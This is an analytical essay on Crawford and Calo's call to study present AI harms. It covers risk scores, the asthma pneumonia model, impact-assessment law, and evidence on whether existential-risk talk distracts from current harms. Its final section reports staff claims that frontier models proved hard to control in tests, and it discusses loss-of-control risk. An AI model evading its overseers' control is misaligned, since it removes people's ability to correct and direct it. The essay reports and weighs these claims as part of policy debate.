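Deciding which kind of equality matters most is a social judgment. It depends partly on how much worse it is to jail someone who would not have reoffended than to release someone who would. The base rates also need scrutiny because they count arrests, not crimes. In an interview with Microsoft Research (2018), Crawford pointed out that the police are far more likely to stop and arrest people of colour and people in poor areas, and said there was "no quick technical fix to bias". Defendants had little chance to raise such points because Northpointe,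 as ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported, kept its calculations secret. Social-systems analysis would make these questions public, but someone would still have to choose between the measures.

### The pneumonia model

Crawford and Calo wrote that a machine-learning technique for predicting pneumonia complications "instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home". No doctor received such an instruction. The example comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death.

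Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. The program's data included these patients and their good outcomes, but not the reason for those outcomes. Crawford and Calo wrongly thought that asthma patients were rarely in the records of people who had needed further care. A hospital that followed the program's prediction and sent asthma patients home would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive.

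The project's most accurate programs were neural networks, whose workings nobody could read. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule. They could have corrected that error, but they judged the networks too risky to use on patients because there might be others like it. They chose a simpler, readable method instead. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer readable method to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It found the asthma pattern again, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

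This case shows why analysts need to know how an institution produced its data, which is the first step of Crawford and Calo's proposal. It is not evidence of harm from a deployed system, because the researchers found the danger before anyone used the model on patients.

The other three examples do concern systems in use, and the harm in each is real or at least plausible. But the people who uncovered the problems used statistics, public records and a matched comparison, not social-systems analysis. The examples therefore support the need for outside scrutiny better than they support the kind Crawford and Calo propose.

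### Were there "no agreed methods"?

Methods for studying the lasting effects of AI systems existed when Crawford and Calo wrote that none was agreed. Saunders and colleagues had just used two standard methods from social science, and governments had required environmental impact assessments since the 1970s. In April 2016 the EU had adopted a duty to assess risky uses of personal data, though it applied only from 2018. But a police force or hospital that wanted to study the wider effects of an AI system had no accepted procedure to follow, so Crawford and Calo's claim was fair if it meant that no method was generally accepted, rather than that none existed.

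Several procedures now exist, and Crawford helped to write an early one. In 2017 she and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University to study the social implications of AI. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) proposed that public agencies disclose the automated decision systems they use or plan to buy, assess their effects on fairness, give outside researchers access, invite public comment, and let people challenge the results. Since 2020, Canada has required many federal departments to complete an impact questionnaire for such systems. In 2025 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42005, which gives organisations voluntary guidance on how and when to assess AI systems' effects on individuals, groups and society.

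The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further by requiring public bodies and some private companies, including lenders that score people's credit, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using most kinds of high-risk AI. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027. The Act also bans some systems outright, including those that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. With these bans, legislators answered Crawford and Calo's question about whether a system should exist at all, but for whole categories of systems rather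 than case by case.

Little evidence yet shows whether impact assessments change outcomes, and the best of it concerns narrower audits. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested facial-analysis products after a public audit had exposed errors in some of them. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21 percent to under 2 percent, while the rate was 31 percent for Amazon, which the first audit had not covered. Publicity probably mattered as much as measurement. After New York City required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from only 18. The law let employers decide whether it applied to them, so nobody could tell how many of the others had broken it.

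Amsterdam came closer to what Crawford and Calo had in mind. Lighthouse Reports and *MIT Technology Review* described in 2025 how the city built a program to select welfare applications for investigation, tested it for bias, and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the program. The developers corrected a bias against migrants, but in a live trial the program wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers, and the city dropped it. The case shows that a public body can study a system and then decide against it. But one case cannot show that such reviews usually work, and the disappointing trial may have influenced the decision more than the council's objections did.

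Crawford and Calo wanted an analysis of "all the possible effects of AI systems on all parties", but in practice a study with that scope has no stopping point. Their own discussion of self-driving cars extends to public transport, congestion, the environment and employment, and each of these has further effects. An agency could delay any system indefinitely by asking for more study, or assess everything superficially and call the work complete. The phrase makes better sense as advice to look widely at first and then study the most serious effects in depth. The EU's assessment is narrower in this way, since it covers specific risks to the people a system is likely to affect. But the organisation that wants to use the system carries out the assessment, and it has an interest in leaving out effects that would count against its plans.

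## Do fears about future AI draw attention from present harms?

The case for studying AI systems already in use does not depend on whether people are distracted from them. But Crawford and Calo's Comment opens with the claim that attention to long-term risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. This claim is about researchers only in the summary line under the headline; in the article itself, it is about public debate. Crawford and Calo gave no figures on papers, grants or careers to support either version.

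One of Crawford and Calo's own observations counts against the claim that fears about future AI distract researchers from present harms. They complained that even the many researchers who reject the idea of a "technological singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, support putting relatively untested systems into social institutions. Those researchers are unlikely to be neglecting present harms because of a fear they don't share. Crawford and Calo also attributed the spread of these systems partly to researchers' enthusiasm, which is a simpler explanation for the neglect.

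### Who is supposed to be distracted?

Calo (2017) restated the claim in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a guide for policymakers. He wrote that disproportionate attention to an "AI apocalypse" could distract policymakers from immediate harms and discourage investment in research on AI's present social effects. He cited the 2016 summary line in support, although that line described a different group as distracted and presented the distraction as fact.

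Calo thought the strongest argument against focusing too much on extinction was that time spent on a remote threat is not available for pressing problems. He acknowledged that any risk to humanity deserves some thought, so he objected only to the amount of attention, and his objection depended on his view that the risk was very small. He saw no path from existing methods to general intelligence, and he doubted that a machine could be primitive enough to pursue a single arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, yet able to outwit humanity. He compared that scenario to the story of King Midas and credited the analogy to Russell, whom he counted among the few AI experts worried about such things.

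Calo's point about general intelligence is less convincing now that general-purpose systems write software and prove new theorems. His doubt about the paperclip machine was weak even in 2017, because a machine can be good at reaching a goal without being able to judge whether the goal is worth reaching. Russell and colleagues' example of a robot vacuum cleaner illustrates this.

The claim spread in 2023, after the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that corporate AI labs were using poor research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In *Noema*, Blake Richards and three co-authors worried that fears of extinction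 would distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers. Claims about each of these groups need different evidence. A survey can measure what the public worries about, but not how a legislature spends its time or what a doctoral student chooses to study.

### What the claim assumes

Every version of the claim has three premises:

- Attention and money are limited.
- Long-term risk and present harms compete with each other, rather than with other subjects.
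- Present harms deserve the attention more.

Attention is limited, but that alone does not show what work on long-term risk displaces. A computer scientist who takes up the problem of safe shutdown might otherwise have studied biased risk scores, or might have worked on faster image recognition, in which case no attention is taken from present harms. The complaint also depends on its premise about what deserves attention. Without that premise, someone who expects AI to escape human control within ten years could equally call work on loan refusals a distraction.

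Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument differently, from articles in the popular media. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

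For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of existential risk. As evidence that politicians still paid attention to present harms, they cited California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported" but accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to reduce existential risk.

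This is a fair answer to the media version of the argument, but the reconstruction leaves out opportunity cost, which Calo thought was the main point. Researchers could neglect present harms even if none of the four effects occurred. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

### Experiments on public opinion

The best experimental evidence is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They cited Crawford and Calo's Comment for the older worry that misguided fears might divert resources. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

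Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: existential risk, immediate risks, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

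Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If it also distracted them from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800, US) |
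|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | not measured | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | not measured | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because a study that tests many hypotheses will find some differences by chance.

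The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is what the distraction claim predicts, though its p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. A better reason to discount the drop than this near miss is that Study 3, with more people, found a small change in the other direction. But Study 3 had only American participants, whereas half of those in Study 2 were British, so nobody has repeated the British part. Overall, the experiments provide no consistent evidence that the headlines reduced concern about present harms. In all groups of Study 3, people rated these harms as more likely than existential ones.

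These results do not settle the claim about researchers. Participants read a few headlines and answered immediately, while a researcher's choice of subject develops over years and depends on grants, jobs, supervisors and what conferences accept. A participant can also give two risks a nine, but a laboratory with money for one new post has to choose between them. A researcher might worry as much as ever about biased risk scores and still accept a job studying how to shut down advanced AI.

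### Laws, searches and grants

Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked for this effect outside the laboratory. He posted the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about existential risk write. He disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk camp than to its critics, and he called each piece of his evidence weak on its own.

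On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses even though the risk of extinction from AI had been in the news for months. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out attention to present harms, though he gave it less weight than the order because an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers.

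He also estimated how Google searches for other topics changed with searches about existential risk. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald named copyright as the possible exception to his conclusion, but his table also shows a small fall for "AI ethics" (0.1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.24). He admitted that his statistical model was not accurate, because it assumed that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search.

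Campaigners against present harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction stories. They also kept their funders. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Grunewald cautioned that foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so a shift in their priorities might not yet have appeared.

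This evidence makes a sudden collapse of interest in present harms implausible. It can't rule out a smaller loss, because ChatGPT had increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI. Interest in present harms may have grown less than it would have without the debate about extinction.

### Two groups of researchers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined papers by researchers, the group that Crawford and Calo's summary line is about. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers in twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. Another 609 covered both.

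Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group, either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller called this a schism, but it looks less severe in some of their other figures. About half of these authors had both safety and ethics keywords in their records. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. That was below the 21.5 percent expected if the labels had been random, but above the 15 percent of pairs within ethics that were connected this way.

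Even if the two fields were completely separate, that would not be evidence that work on long-term risk distracts from present harms. Distraction would require long-term risk to receive people or money that would otherwise have gone to present harms. Two fields can have little contact while both grow, and if they recruit from different places, their separation may mean that they hardly compete. Roytburg and Miller mentioned the distraction argument as one source of tension between the fields but did not try to judge it.

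The equal numbers do not refute the claim either. "Safety" in their count includes work on jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to break its rules) and on interpreting how models work, much of which concerns systems already in use. The count also includes two conference series devoted largely to ethics and leaves out company reports and preprints. A proper test would follow researchers over time and compare what they worked on before and after their departments received new funding for long-term safety. None of these studies did that, so the claim about researchers is still unproven after ten years.

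### Which risks deserve the attention?

Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction mattered less than the underlying disagreement over how large the risks are. In June 2023, *Nature* had published the editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also thought this image let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

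The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied that the editors had overlooked a basic rule of safety. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In a simple version, a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. The precaution is worth taking if

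p × L > C, or p > C / L.

A precaution against a loss a thousand times larger is justified at a thousandth of the probability. Price's example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. He suggested that the accident rate of commercial aviation, which he put at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, would be only a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a danger to eight billion people.

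One objection is that this rule lets anyone halt anything by imagining a big enough catastrophe. Price accepted this for tiny probabilities but replied that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5 percent. Such estimates are guesses, but to ignore the risk altogether, someone would have to be confident that they are several orders of magnitude too high.

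Price's rule is a reason not to dismiss long-term risk, but it does not determine how much attention the risk should get. Real precautions seldom remove a danger completely, so a budget decision depends on how much another million dollars would lower the probability of catastrophe, compared with how much it would help people harmed by existing systems. Calo had already accepted that a remote threat deserves some thought, so Price's reply does not refute his argument about proportion. It also does not resolve the editors' worry about regulation, because a sincere warning can still help companies.

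Some measures address both present harms and future risks. In *TIME* in 2023, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan noted that independent audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch systems that subvert human control. Price likewise wanted one community to work on both.

### Are "near-term" and "long-term" the right categories?

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone cited Crawford and Calo's Comment as an example of hostility between two camps. They argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate matters, all of which vary by degree: how advanced the AI is ("capabilities"), how far into the future its effects reach ("impacts"), how well people understand a problem ("certainty"), and how large the harm could be ("extremity"). The scheme applies as follows to autonomous weapons and medical AI, both of which they listed as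 near-term.

| Dimension | Autonomous weapons | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing AI is sufficient | Existing AI is sufficient |
| Impacts | Deaths now, and an arms race that may last decades | Treatment decisions now, and lasting changes in access to care |
| Certainty | Fairly high for limited use, low for attacks by millions of drones | High for a known error such as the asthma rule, lower for effects on doctors and patients |
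| Extremity | From a single death to mass killing | Usually one patient at a time, but possibly very many patients |

The two subjects involve similar capabilities and differ most in how extreme they are. Russell's forecast about numbers is both uncertain and extreme, so his essay reasons much as people do about long-term risk, even though it concerns near-term technology. Medical AI is also hard to put in a single category. Crawford and Calo wanted to know how AiCure, an app that checks whether patients take their medicine and reports to their doctors, was changing the doctor-patient relationship. That effect is slow and uncertain, although the system is simple and already in use. Altman's fear of two-tier medicine was similar.

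The four dimensions do not cover who suffers the harm, which was central to Crawford and Calo's argument. Prunkl and Whittlestone treated this separately, as a moral disagreement over whether to give priority to the worst-off. Someone who gives them priority may choose to work on biased loan decisions however likely extinction is.

### Loss of control as a policy question

Ten years after Crawford and Calo grouped loss of control with thought experiments, people inside AI companies treat it as a current policy issue. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November, Axios reported that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these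 models had been hard to control in tests. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting governments block risky training.

Critics had long argued that such warnings serve the companies. In a 2023 essay for *Undark*, Calo accepted that most of the people who signed the extinction statement were sincere, but he thought discussing a hypothetical threat demanded far less of them than dealing with bias, job losses and energy use. Warnings of doom also advertise the product, because they imply that the technology is powerful. He answered the suggestion that society could attend to both kinds of risk by saying that "money and attention are finite". Swoboda and colleagues thought fear would be a risky strategy for a company, since frightened voters and politicians tend to want more regulation. In 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory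 capture", in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Large companies can indeed afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor.

The marketing explanation fits the 2023 statement better than it fits employees who ask a government to help slow their own industry, or who doubt that their employer's best product is safe to sell. Sacks's objection is harder to dismiss, because a rule can protect both the public and the largest companies. But neither objection bears on whether the models are hard to control, which depends on tests that outsiders mostly cannot see. If the staff are right, some of what Crawford and Calo called future risk already exists inside the companies, which weakens the premise that present harms deserve attention more than future ones. It also makes the two concerns more likely to compete for attention, because a legislature drafting rules for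 the most advanced models has less time for loan refusals and risk scores.
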